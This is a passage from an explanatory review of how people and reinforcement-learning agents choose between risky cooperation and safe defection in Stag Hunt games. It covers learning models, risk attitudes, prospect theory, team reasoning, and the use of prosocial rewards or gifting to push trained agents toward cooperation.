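People also had much less experience than the DQN agents. The later human figures come from round 8 or round 15, while the agents took 20,000 steps just for their exploration rate to reach its minimum. More practice might have pushed people further towards Hare in the riskiest games. But Stag became more common with practice when people played only the game with a basin of 0.385, so the downward trend may not hold in every game.

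People in this comparison changed partners between rounds, while each DQN agent trained with the same partner throughout. People choose Stag more often when they keep a partner, so the gap might have been wider if they had also kept the same one.

### When people have to discover the payoffs

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (*Games*, 2026) reports an experiment without two of these differences. Its 45 pairs of people did not know the payoffs, and they kept the same partner for at least 100 rounds. Each person steered a mouse along a track on a computer screen, with the stag at one end and the hare at the other. Both ends were 20 steps from the start, and each step used energy. The players couldn't talk, but they could see each other move.

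The two players' first combination of choices was joint Stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, joint Hare in 27% and different targets in 17%. They reached it after a third of a second on average, so some players may have changed direction later. About 65% of individual choices were Stag.

That rate is low for a game whose payoffs favor Stag. Joint Stag paid 4, Hare paid 1 and Stag alone paid 0, which gives p* = 0.25 and a basin of 0.75. The paper describes joint Hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but with these payoffs Stag is risk-dominant. In the 16-game experiment, where people knew the payoffs, 97% ended up choosing Stag in a game with a similar basin.

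Caution is a poor explanation for the difference, because Stag earns 2.6 on average against a partner who chooses Stag 65% of the time, while Hare earns 1. More likely, some pairs took a long time to discover the payoff from joint Stag, or never did. The totals can't show whether most pairs played joint Hare early on or a few pairs played it throughout. About 12 pairs choosing Hare for a whole session would account for every round of joint Hare.

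Players could also see each other move, which made Stag safer than the payoffs alone would make it. A player who saw the partner heading for the hare could turn around and lose only the energy spent on a few steps instead of the whole reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people learn unknown payoffs than about whether they will take a risk on a partner.

### Why slow and error-prone learners did better

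The same paper includes a learning model. Each simulated player begins by choosing Stag half the time. After taking an action, the player increases the probability p of taking it again:

new p = p + α(1 − p) × (total earned from that action so far) / (h × number of rounds so far).

The learning rate α determines how strongly the player reacts. Suppose α = 1, the fastest setting. If both players choose Stag in the first round, each earns 4 and their probability of choosing Stag rises from 0.5 to 1, so they choose it in every later round. A player who chooses Hare in the first round earns 1, and their probability of choosing Hare rises to 0.625. A player who chooses Stag alone earns 0, and their probabilities don't change. The first few rounds therefore largely decide the outcome, and only about half of the simulated pairs ended up both choosing Stag.

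With α = 0.1, a successful hunt in the first round raises the probability of Stag only to 0.55, and choosing Hare raises the probability of Hare only to 0.5125. The pair keeps trying both actions for many rounds, so early luck matters less. At the start, a player's probability of choosing Stag rises by 5 percentage points in a quarter of cases and falls by 1.25 points in half of them, so on average it rises. About 90% of these pairs ended with both players choosing Stag.

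Occasional mistakes helped the fast learners. If two players have come to prefer Hare but each chooses Stag by mistake 20% to 30% of the time, both will choose Stag in 4% to 9% of rounds, which gives them another chance to discover its reward. Joint Stag was most common at these error rates. More frequent mistakes made behaviour too erratic for fast learners, although slow learners still did well with error rates up to about 50%.

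This result is compatible with the earlier finding that exploration drives learners away from Stag, because the games carry very different risks. With a basin of 0.75, Stag is a good bet even if the partner mistakenly chooses Hare 30% of the time, but that many mistakes would make it a bad bet in the DQN agents' medium-risk game. Choosing Stag alone there also lowers a DQN agent's estimate of Stag's value, whereas in the *Games* model it never makes a player less likely to choose Stag again.

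The benefit of slow learning also depends on the payoffs. At the start, the average movement is towards Stag only if the payoff for joint Stag is more than twice the payoff for Hare. When a lone Stag hunter gets nothing, this is also the condition for Stag to be risk-dominant. If the payoff for joint Stag were 1.5 instead of 4, slow learners would drift towards Hare. The model therefore gives no reason to expect slow learning to help in the riskier Stag Hunts.

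The paper notes that people and its fast learners both reached joint Stag about half the time, but the human figure is a share of rounds, in sessions that averaged about 115 rounds, while the model's figure is a share of simulations, each of which could run for 100,000 rounds. Changing α from 1 to 0.1 also raises the model's result from about 50% to 90%, so whether the learners match or beat people depends on α.

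### The Stag Hunt on a network

*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2013) compared people with simulated players in the same Stag Hunt, although the simulated players did not learn by reinforcement. The experiment involved 80 people in groups of 20. Each person had five neighbours and chose one action to play against all of them. Each group played 30 rounds on each of four networks, and people had different neighbours on each network.

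The payoffs were h = 5, c = 4, m = 3 and g = 1, so p* was two thirds and Hare was risk-dominant. People knew the payoffs, and after each round they saw how many of their neighbours had chosen each action. Some networks had random links, while others consisted of tight groups of five with few links to outsiders.

The simulated players used a rule called myopic best reply: each assumed that its neighbours would repeat their last choices, then chose the action with the higher payoff. Under this rule, a player with five neighbours chooses Stag only if at least four of them have just done so. When the simulated players had a 10% chance of making a mistake, every simulation ended with the whole network choosing Hare, even if 80% of players had started with Stag.

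A few mistakes can have this effect because best reply spreads them. Suppose everyone intends to choose Stag, but each player chooses Hare by mistake 10% of the time. In any round, about 8% of players will see at least two of their five neighbours choose Hare. Those players switch to Hare, which gives their neighbours a reason to switch too.

People started with Stag about 85% of the time and quickly moved to almost full coordination on it. Antonioni and colleagues found that people responded to their neighbours much more gradually than best reply predicts. Under best reply, crossing the two-thirds threshold should raise the probability of Stag from 0 to 100%, but the estimated increase was only 7 to 9 percentage points. People were also 50 to 57 percentage points more likely to choose Stag if they had chosen it in the previous round, after allowing for what their neighbours did. Some of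 this difference may reflect lasting differences between individuals rather than habit.

This steadiness would keep a few mistakes from turning a whole group towards Hare. It might also explain part of the gap between people and some learning programs, even if people are no more trusting. But best reply uses only the last round, while a reinforcement learner with a low learning rate averages over many rounds and can also ignore an occasional mistake. The simulated players' failure is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learners would fail the same way.

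The shape of the network made no clear difference to how often people chose Stag. Simulations in which players always made the best reply predicted a difference, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which network would produce more Stag choices. When the researchers gave the simulated players the rule that people actually followed, the predicted difference disappeared. Simulations aren't always wrong in this way. *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (Broere, Buskens and colleagues, 2019) tested 240 people and found that computational models predicted their results better when the network was less random.

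The network game had a basin of one third, the same as a game in the 16-game experiment where only 10% of people ended up choosing Stag. The two groups' final rates of choosing Stag were near opposite extremes, a bigger difference than any between people and DQN agents in the table. In the network game, the possible loss was smaller relative to the benefit of joint Stag, and players kept the same neighbours for 30 rounds and faced only one set of payoffs. Researchers who don't match such details could easily mistake their effects for a difference between people and machines.

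### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have pairs of people and pairs of learners play the same games, with identical payoffs and not just equal basins. The basins would need to range from about 0.1 to 0.75, because the gap seems to be large in easy games and small or absent in hard ones. The researchers would also need to measure the same outcome for both groups, such as the share of pairs in each round in which both players choose Stag.

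A comparison of people and learners should give both the same information. Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues report in the supplementary information to *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that people reached joint Stag more readily when they knew their partner's payoffs as well as their own. A learner that knows the payoffs can also update its rating of an action it didn't take, based on what that action would have earned. When Nikolaychuk replaced the simple reinforcement learner with one of this kind, people earned about 0.11 more per round in the Stag Hunt. Testing both groups with and without the payoff table would separate the effect of information from the effect of being human.

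Matching should also be the same, with either fixed partners or new partners drawn from a pool of the same size. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues cite an experiment by Feltovich and Oda (2014) in which people who didn't know their partner's payoffs often coordinated faster and earned more if they kept the same partner. If players change partners, each pool should count as one observation.

Experience is the hardest condition to match. A typical reinforcement learner has hardly begun to learn after 15 rounds, and few people would pay attention for 20,000. But longer human experiments are possible and can change the conclusion. In a market game that lasted 1,200 rounds, Friedman and colleagues (2015) found that pairs competed hard for the first few dozen rounds and colluded almost fully after a few hundred. Huck and colleagues (2017) showed some players what their other options would have earned.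 This increased cooperation during the first 30 rounds but reduced it from about round 150 onwards.

Researchers could record people and learning programs from the first round and compare them at several points. Some programs should start untrained, and others should first practise with different partners on other coordination games, since people arrive with years of experience of cooperating. Researchers should choose the learning rate and exploration schedule in advance or report results for a wide range of settings. They could also test what each group has learned by adding a few final rounds in which people don't see the results and the programs stop learning and exploring.

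## Do people and learners weigh safety against payoff differently?

A fair test would measure the gap between people and learners without explaining it. Two players who face the same payoffs can choose differently for at least four reasons, and each would produce a different pattern of choices.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Taste for risk | People and learners choose differently even when both know exactly how likely the partner is to choose Stag |
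| Concern for the partner | People choose Stag more often when choosing Hare would cost the partner more |
| Starting expectations | People and learners differ most in the first rounds |
| Response to experience | People and learners start alike and then drift apart |

The evidence suggests that people and standard learners differ mainly in their starting expectations and in how they respond to the size of the shared reward. There is little evidence that people choose Stag because they enjoy the risk.

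### Taste for risk

A standard reinforcement learner is trained to maximise its average reward, so it treats an even chance of 2 or −6 the same as a certain −2 and gives no extra weight to safety. When it learns to choose Hare, this is usually because its partner acted too randomly early in training for Stag to give a higher average reward than Hare.

Many people dislike gambling with money, but that would push them towards Hare, so it can't explain why they choose Stag more often than learners in the easier games. It also seems unlikely to explain why this difference disappears in the riskiest games, because paying people in lottery tickets, which should neutralise risk aversion, barely changed their choices in the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues.

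A strong enough taste for risk could change behaviour a great deal, as Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, show mathematically. They replace a gamble's average payoff with its entropic risk measure,

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × payoff)).

A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs, which makes the player risk-seeking. A negative β gives extra weight to low payoffs, which makes her risk-averse. As β approaches 0, the measure becomes the ordinary average. The threshold belief is then

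p*(β) = (e^(βm) − e^(βg)) / ((e^(βh) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βm) − e^(βg))).

For the medium-risk game with h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −6, this gives:

| β | Attitude | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Risk-averse | 0.988 |
| 0 | Risk-neutral | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | Risk-seeking | 0.599 |
| 1 | More risk-seeking | 0.368 |

Stag becomes the better choice against a 50–50 partner once β exceeds about 0.69. A player with that β is indifferent between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or −6, even though the gamble loses 2 on average. Few people would give up a certain 1 for that gamble, so risk-seeking is an unlikely reason for choosing Stag in this game.

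Mohammadi and colleagues also add risk attitudes to the long-run theory described earlier, in which risk-neutral populations end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their version, sufficiently risk-seeking populations end up at joint Stag, and sufficiently risk-averse ones end up at joint Hare even where Stag is risk-dominant. Players in this theory know the payoffs and can see what the population is doing, so the result doesn't directly describe programs that learn by trial and error.

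Risk attitudes can also divide a population permanently. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0. Risk-seeking players with β = 2 make up 30% of the population, and the rest are risk-averse, with β = −0.5. Risk-seekers prefer Stag when more than 2% of the population chooses it, while risk-averse players prefer it only when more than 88% does. If all the risk-seekers choose Stag and everyone else chooses Hare, the share of Stag is 30%, so nobody wants to switch.

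The average payoff in that state is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would earn if all chose Hare and less than half the 4 they would earn if all chose Stag. An even split between Stag and Hare at the end of a human experiment could therefore reflect lasting differences between people, or a group that hadn't settled yet.

### Why optimism and risk-seeking are hard to tell apart

A player who expects too much of her partner can behave exactly like one who enjoys gambling. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to design optimistic learners. These learners evaluate outcomes with the same entropic measure, which can also be read as the average payoff the learner would get if everyone behaved more favourably than they really do, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the imagined and real behaviour.

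Suppose a player in the medium-risk game has β = 0.5 and a partner who chooses Stag 60% of the time. Under the second interpretation, she values Stag as if the partner chose it 98.8% of the time, which would give an average payoff of 1.90. Subtracting the 0.90 penalty for this wishful thinking makes Stag worth about 1.00 to her, the same as Hare. We can't tell from her choice whether she likes the gamble or has convinced herself that the partner will choose Stag.

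Researchers therefore need more than choices in the game to separate the two. They can ask players how likely they think the partner is to choose Stag, or replace the partner with a random device with known odds. The lottery-ticket payments are a third method, and results from them suggest that expectations matter more.

Optimism can help learning programs reach a higher but riskier reward. Zhang and colleagues trained two agents that each moved around a loop of four positions and shared one reward. The reward was highest when both were at position 2, but they lost 10 points if one slipped to a neighbouring position. They could also earn a smaller reward at position 4, where slips mattered less. Risk-neutral learning mostly led them to the safer position and optimistic learning to the better one. The researchers calculated the values exactly in this test, so unlucky samples can't explain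 the difference.

The benefit was much smaller in the second test, in which two agents balanced a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2 points (standard deviation 1.6) and ordinary Q-learning averaged 167.1 (standard deviation 4.1). Hysteretic Q-learning, an older method that learns less from disappointing results than from good ones, averaged 167.9. Both tests differ from a Stag Hunt because the agents shared all their rewards, so neither could protect itself at the other's expense.

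### What caution does to a learner

Making a learner risk-averse lowers its chance of choosing Stag. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study learners that subtract a multiple, β, of the standard deviation of an action's payoff from its average. (Here a positive β means risk-averse.) When Hare pays the same whatever the partner does, only Stag loses value, and the learner needs a partner whose probability of choosing Stag, q, satisfies

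q > p* + β × √(q(1 − q)).

With β = 0.1, the threshold in the medium-risk game rises from 0.875 to about 0.904. (The published formula divides the last term by h − g, which doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions.) Adding this kind of caution to protect cooperation from an unpredictable partner will therefore make cooperation harder to sustain.

Ganguly and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe the collapse of cooperation between ordinary learners as irreversible once a noisy partner has pushed them past the threshold. A policy-gradient learner moves towards Stag whenever its partner chooses Stag often enough, so it can recover if the partner becomes reliable while the learner still tries Stag occasionally. But it may recover very slowly, because by then it rarely chooses Stag.

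Caution can also protect learners when a partner behaves unexpectedly. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, pairs of agents played a Stag Hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. They received 4 points each for hunting Stag together, 2 for hunting Hare and 0 for hunting Stag alone. Strongly risk-averse pairs settled on Hare and earned about 20 points per episode, while less risk-averse pairs settled on Stag and earned nearly 60. The experimenters then made one partner depart from its trained behaviour some of the time, which sharply reduced the Stag hunters' returns but reduced the Hare hunters' only slightly.

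(The paper's theory uses a larger risk parameter to mean more risk aversion, while its experiments use it to mean less. The experimental reading is more plausible, because the separate risk-neutral baseline also settled on Stag.)

The same researchers trained agents in Overcooked, which has no safe private option. Moderate risk aversion did little harm to pairs that had trained together. When a partner departed from its trained behaviour 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their usual return, while the less cautious and risk-neutral agents kept under 40%. Caution therefore seems to harm cooperation most when agents have a safe private option like Hare.

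### Simulated people and prospect theory

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes in more detail how people treat risk. People compare each outcome with a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they become less sensitive to each extra unit as gains or losses grow. They also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

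In a common version of prospect theory, a gain of x is valued at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose a player in the medium-risk game has a reference point of 0 and is 90% sure that her partner will choose Stag. If she were risk-neutral, she would choose Stag, which pays 1.2 on average. Under prospect theory with the usual probability weights, she treats the 10% chance of losing 6 as if it were about 17%. Stag is then worth about −0.54 to her and Hare is worth 1, so she chooses Hare. She would need to be about 98% sure that her partner will choose Stag before choosing it herself.

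If she instead takes the joint-Stag payoff of 2 for granted, Hare feels like a certain loss of 1, and her threshold falls to about 91%. Prospect theory can therefore make very different predictions for the same person, depending on a reference point that researchers can't observe directly.

Both of these thresholds are above the risk-neutral one, but the simulated humans in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* reached Stag more often than AI agents did. The study had no human subjects, and prospect theory appears to explain little of the result. Its "aware" humans assume that the partner will make the best reply to whatever they choose. They therefore expect 3 from Stag and 1 from Hare, and choose Stag however much they dislike losses. But the players move at the same time, so a real partner couldn't respond to their choice.

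The study's "learning" humans also estimate a separate value for each pair of actions and track how often their partner chooses each action, whereas its AI agents only rate their own actions. In the one-round Stag Hunt, prospect theory changed a simulated human's choice in no more than about 0.4% of steps. The results are therefore better evidence about the benefits of modelling a partner than about human attitudes to loss.

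*Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021) also uses prospect theory to simulate players and has no human data. Its Stag Hunt sets h = 5, c = m = 1 and g = −1, which makes Stag risk-dominant with a basin of 0.67. The paper concludes that human biases, particularly optimism, help people coordinate.

In the equilibrium where both players randomise, the probability that each chooses Stag is also the threshold belief, meaning how confident a player must be that their partner will choose Stag before choosing it too. If loss aversion raises this probability from 0.33 to 0.5, players need more confidence in their partners, so Stag becomes harder to reach. Part of the researchers' argument, however, treats a higher probability as better coordination.

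In the second, more informative test, two simulated hunters moved along a canyon of 16 positions, with hares at one and stags at another. The hunters learned to go to the stag when the reference point was low, so that most outcomes counted as gains, and to the hare when it was high.

The way these simulated hunters weighted probabilities largely explains this result. They treat a 50% chance of the better outcome as about 70% when every outcome counts as a gain, but as only about 30% when every outcome counts as a loss, because the extra weight then goes to the worse outcome. The simulation therefore shows how much optimism could help, but it provides no evidence that people are optimistic in this way.

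Ferreira and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the hunters reasoned about each other. A level-0 player acts at random, and each higher-level player chooses the best response to a partner one level below. In the canyon, a few levels of reasoning made Stag more common. In a one-round Stag Hunt, however, extra levels make no difference, because a level-1 player chooses the risk-dominant action and players at every higher level do best by matching it. This kind of reasoning therefore can't explain why so many people start with Stag when Hare is risk-dominant, unless they assume that a level-0 partner favors Stag.

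### Concern for the partner

As explained earlier, a player who cares about her partner needs less confidence to choose Stag. If she gives weight w to the partner's payoff and 1 − w to her own, the advantage of Stag over Hare becomes

p(h − c) − (1 − p)(m − g) + w(c − g).

The last term is the effect of her concern, and it doesn't depend on how likely the partner is to choose Stag. A standard independent learner has w = 0, so this term doesn't affect its choices.

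Even a small concern could explain a striking result from Kendall's experiment, which Silva uses to argue that people respond to the size of the shared reward. After a shift that makes Stag alone pay 0, the two games have these payoffs:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Stag (h) | 14 | 84 |
| Hare against Stag (c) | 3 | 73 |
| Joint Hare (m) | 13 | 13 |
| Stag alone (g) | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold for a selfish player | 0.54 | 0.54 |
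| Threshold with w = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| People choosing Stag, first round | 64% | 81% |
| People choosing Stag, round 75 | 50% | 88% |

A selfish player has the same threshold in both games. For a player who gives her partner 10% of the weight, the threshold barely changes in the first game but falls by more than half in the second. That is because a player who leaves her partner and takes the hare gains 3 points in the first game and 73 in the second, while the partner gets 0.

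Silva's wider data offer some evidence against concern for the partner as the main explanation. If people mainly wanted to help their partners, they should choose Stag more often when it adds more to the partner's payoff. Silva measured this benefit as half of what choosing Stag adds, on average, when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Across his ten experiments, this measure did not significantly predict people's choices. The test is fairly weak, because he measured the benefit in each experiment's own points, which could be worth different amounts in different experiments.

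### The size of the shared reward

Silva's own explanation is that the large payoff from joint Stag attracts people's attention. He rescales every game so that Stag alone pays 0 and joint Stag pays 1. Let a be the rescaled payoff for joint Hare and b the rescaled payoff for Hare against a partner who chose Stag. He compares the pull of Stag's payoff,

e / (e + e^a),

with the pull of Hare's lower risk,

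e^a / (e^a + e^(1 − b)).

The game's relative salience is the first quantity divided by the second. It is 0.97 in Kendall's first game and 1.38 in Kendall's second game. These formulas come from a standard model of choice in which people also have personal tastes that the experimenter can't see.

Each 0.01 increase in relative salience was associated with about 0.45 percentage points more Stag choices in the first round and 0.82 points more in the last, so people became more sensitive to the payoffs as they gained experience. They also didn't treat Stag and Hare symmetrically. Silva found that, on average, relative salience had to exceed about 1.15 for most people to keep choosing Stag, while most soon chose Hare once it was below 1.

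Kendall's two games provide the clearest evidence that people weigh payoffs differently from standard learners. In both games, a player forgoes 11 points by choosing Hare when the partner chooses Stag, and loses 13 by choosing Stag when the partner chooses Hare. Those two differences determine a policy-gradient learner's average update, so a learner that starts from the same point should, on average, change its behaviour in the same way in both games. But by the end, people chose Stag 38 percentage points more often in the second game than in the first. The games also have the same optimisation premium, so stronger incentives to choose correctly can't explain the difference.

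Q-learners might respond to the larger payoffs because these make their estimates noisier. But in the long-run condition that Geng and colleagues derived, the ratio between the two sides is about 1.18 in both games, so that measure too gives no reason to expect learners to favour Stag more in the second game.

Kendall's result needs to be replicated because it comes from only four sessions of each game. Silva didn't measure attention directly, so people may have noticed the larger reward, cared about their partners, or expected others to find joint Stag more tempting.

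Relative salience also doesn't help compare people and DQN agents in the usual machine learning games. When Hare's payoff is the same whatever the partner does, a and b both equal the threshold belief p*. Relative salience then depends only on p*, so two games with the same basin also have the same relative salience. The difference between people and learners in Kendall's games appears only when researchers vary Hare's payoff against a partner who chooses Stag.

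### What people expect before they have any experience

In the easier games, people start out choosing Stag much more often than untrained learners do, which makes Stag worth choosing again. They may do so as much from habit as from studying the payoff table. Belloc and colleagues (2019) found that people chose Stag more often under time pressure. If people have learned from everyday life that cooperation usually pays, Stag may be their first instinct, and thinking longer gives them time to notice the risk. But a deadline can also make people misread the payoffs, so the result doesn't prove that people trust their partners more when rushed.

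Another possibility is that people reason as members of a team. In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?", and either Stag or Hare can be a sensible answer. In the theory of team reasoning, developed by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden among others, a player asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Two team reasoners will both choose Stag, because that outcome is best for both of them.

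Team reasoning doesn't remove the risk, however, if a player isn't sure that her partner thinks the same way. Suppose that each player reasons as a team member with probability r and otherwise chooses Hare, which pays m either way. If team reasoners choose Stag, each of them earns rh + (1 − r)g on average. The plan beats having everyone choose Hare only when

r > (m − g) / (h − g).

When Hare is safe, this threshold is the original one, p*. In the medium-risk game, a team reasoner must still be more than 87.5% sure that her partner is also a team reasoner to choose Stag. Team reasoning can explain why someone might be that confident, but a less confident player should still choose Hare.

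Team reasoning could also explain the result from Kendall's games, since the pair gains far more from choosing Stag together in the second game. But concern for the partner or attraction to a large reward could explain it too. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to ask people what they expected and what they were trying to achieve, or use games in which the explanations predict different choices.

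### Are people reinforcement learners too?

Comparing "people" with "reinforcement learners" can be misleading, because economists have long used reinforcement models, such as Roth and Erev's, to describe people. In 1998, Erev and Roth tested such models on games with a single equilibrium in which players randomise. Coordination games are harder for these models to predict, because small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes.

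Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined reinforcement with learning from missed opportunities in a model called experience-weighted attraction. A player credits the action she took with its full payoff, and credits the other action with a fraction δ of what it would have earned. She learns only from her own payoffs if δ = 0, and as much from the action she didn't take as from the one she did if δ = 1.

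Suppose a player in the medium-risk Stag Hunt chooses Hare and then sees that her partner chose Stag. She earns 1 but would have earned 2 from Stag. With δ = 0, the round strengthens only Hare. With δ = 0.8, Hare gets a credit of 1 and Stag gets 1.6, so the round strengthens Stag more than Hare, even though she chose Hare and was rewarded for it. A standard Q-learner updates only the action it took, so this round would not change its value for Stag.

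Camerer and Ho found that a learning model fitted human play in a coordination game better when it gave some weight to missed payoffs than when it used pure reinforcement. Similarly, Crawford found that the Roth–Erev model fitted the minimum-effort game better when simulated players could also learn from other players' success.

Reinforcement models describe gradual trends well, including how similar groups settle on different outcomes. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model does this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes people's reciprocity and initial inclination to cooperate rather than explaining where they come from.

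Pure reinforcement most clearly fails to explain people's choices when they change their behaviour before they have new experience to learn from. For example, before anyone had received a payoff in Clark and Sefton's experiment, people who knew they would keep the same partner chose Stag more often than those who would not.

In the minimum-effort experiment, also, most students chose the highest effort as soon as the experimenters removed the charge for it. They could work out that their earlier experience no longer applied. A pure reinforcement learner would have changed only gradually, because its low-effort choices had a long record of success.

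## How can learners be trained to take the cooperative risk?

People usually come to a Stag Hunt with some idea of what their partner will do. A standard learner has to form one while its partner is still acting at random, and in the riskier games this teaches it to choose Hare. Developers have tried to correct this by changing the reward, the games learners practise on, or how learners update their estimates. Most of these changes make joint Stag more likely, but some also leave the learner open to exploitation or make it unreliable with new partners.

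### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

Researchers already knew that two agents trained on their joint reward reach joint Stag more easily. In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether changing only one agent's reward would also help. They gave that agent the prosocial reward described earlier, with weight α on its partner's payoff and 1 − α on its own.

Their theorem covers every Stag Hunt. Raising either agent's α enlarges the basin of Stag, and at some level of α, never more than 1, one such agent is enough to make joint Stag the only outcome the pair can settle on.

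The first part holds because concern for the partner adds α(c − g) to Stag's advantage over Hare, however likely the partner is to choose Stag. The threshold belief therefore becomes

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / [(h − c) + (m − g)].

Since c is greater than g, the threshold falls as α rises. In the game with g = −6, an α of 0.5 halves the threshold to 0.4375.

An agent with α = 0.5 prefers Stag against a 50–50 partner in every Stag Hunt, however large the possible loss. It weights its own and its partner's payoffs equally, so it values a mismatch at (c + g)/2 whichever player hunted alone. The expected values of Stag and Hare therefore differ only because joint Stag pays h and joint Hare pays m, and h is always greater than m. Two such agents that start at 50–50 will move towards Stag.

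The second part of the theorem is weaker than it sounds. The threshold reaches zero when

α = (m − g) / (c − g).

If Hare is safe, meaning it pays the same whatever the partner does, c equals m and the required α is 1, so the agent must ignore its own reward. If Hare pays more when the partner hunts the stag, a lower α is enough, such as 0.86 when h = 2, c = 1.5, m = 1 and g = −2. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with α close to 1 may hurt itself more than it helps its partner, so they mostly used α = 0.5 in their experiments. At that level, one prosocial agent improves the odds of joint Stag but doesn't guarantee it.

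Suppose a selfish learner and a prosocial learner with α = 0.5 both start by choosing Stag half the time in the game with g = −6. On average, Stag is worth 0.5 more than Hare to the prosocial learner and 3 less to the selfish one, so the selfish learner moves towards Hare faster than the prosocial learner moves towards Stag. Once the selfish learner chooses Stag less than 43.75% of the time, the prosocial learner starts moving towards Hare too.

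### Where one prosocial agent was enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer's policy-gradient agents had random starting points, many of them more favourable than 50–50. In the two-player game with h = 2 and c = m = 1, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although some pairs still ended up playing Hare.

With five agents, the effect of making some of them prosocial depended on who played with whom. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. On a star network, where four outer agents were linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would choose Stag. On a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and sometimes even several didn't help.

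The payoffs explain the difference. An outer agent on the star has only one neighbour, so a reliable central agent removes all the outer agent's risk. On the full network, each agent has four neighbours. With g = −6, an agent with three stag hunters and one hare hunter as neighbours earns an average of 0 from Stag and 1 from Hare. Stag therefore earns more than Hare only if all four neighbours choose Stag, and a single prosocial agent is only one of those four.

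Even a wholly prosocial group failed in the weak-link game, a relative of the minimum-effort game. Each of five agents chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned

A × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort.

Five prosocial agents still coordinated poorly on the highest effort, even when A was high. Concern for others gives an agent little reason to work harder, because extra effort helps nobody unless that agent is the only one making the lowest effort. When everyone chooses at random, the other four agents all choose effort 5 in only one of 1,296 rounds on average. Moving from effort 4 to effort 5 therefore benefits a selfish agent only if A is above 1,296. If an agent gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, its own effort counts for 0.6 instead of 1, and the required A is still about 778.

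Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested prosocial rewards in the three grid games described earlier and in a version of the Atari game Pong where both players earned a point whenever either hit the ball. If one missed, the other received a penalty that grew with the length of the rally. Agents learned from raw pixels. Prosocial rewards helped in all four games, but they helped least in the grid Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of the plant-harvesting game.

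Making one agent prosocial was often enough to produce cooperation in the harvesting game but made little difference in the grid Stag Hunt. In the harvesting game, an agent that waits for plants to mature makes it easier for its partner to discover that waiting brings more reward. In the grid Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, and early in training that agent usually meets it alone and is penalized. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag, because its penalty doesn't benefit its partner. When both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt to spare the other the penalty.

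### What a prosocial reward can cost

A prosocial agent can do badly if the game turns out to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent with α = 0.5 values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1 when its partner defects, and values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5 when its partner cooperates. It will therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner will learn to defect, getting 5 and leaving the agent with 0.

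*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Rewarding one of the two agents with the sum of both payoffs shifts the equilibrium to one where that agent cooperates and its partner defects.

Prosociality can also lower an agent's own payoff in a true Stag Hunt if the partner doesn't adapt. Suppose the partner chooses Stag 60% of the time in the game with g = −6 and never changes. An agent with α = 0.5 will keep choosing Stag, because 60% is above its threshold of 43.75%. Its own payoff will average −1.2, whereas Hare would give it 1. In the theorem, the agent's early sacrifices are worthwhile because the partner learns from them.

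Peysakhovich and Lerer mention slower learning as another drawback. In many environments an agent has little influence over what others earn, so including their payoffs in its reward mostly adds noise.

### Letting agents pay each other

Wang and colleagues object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to make agents care about each other. The objection matters less to a developer who only wants to change their own agent. They tested gifting, where each agent stays selfish but can give away part of its reward. In their Stag Hunts, an agent could choose Stag or Hare and add a gift of 10 points to either choice.

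In a one-round game, the giver always loses 10 points and gets nothing in return, so each action scores higher without the gift. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifting adds no new pure equilibria. Fully trained agents should stop giving, so gifts can affect only the path learning takes.

Gifting helped most where the risk was highest. The share of DQN runs ending in joint Stag rose from 0% to 19.0% in the high-risk game and from 8.6% to 21.4% in the medium-risk game. It also rose from 0% to 19.7% when agents repeated the medium-risk game ten times, and from 5.1% to 7.4% in groups of four. In the low-risk game it fell from 25.4% to 22.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder there. Chance could also explain a difference that small, given 1,024 runs of each version.

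They attribute the gains to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. That can't be quite right in a one-round game, because the recipient gets the gift whichever action it has chosen. The gift adds the same amount to the payoffs for Stag and Hare, so p* doesn't change.

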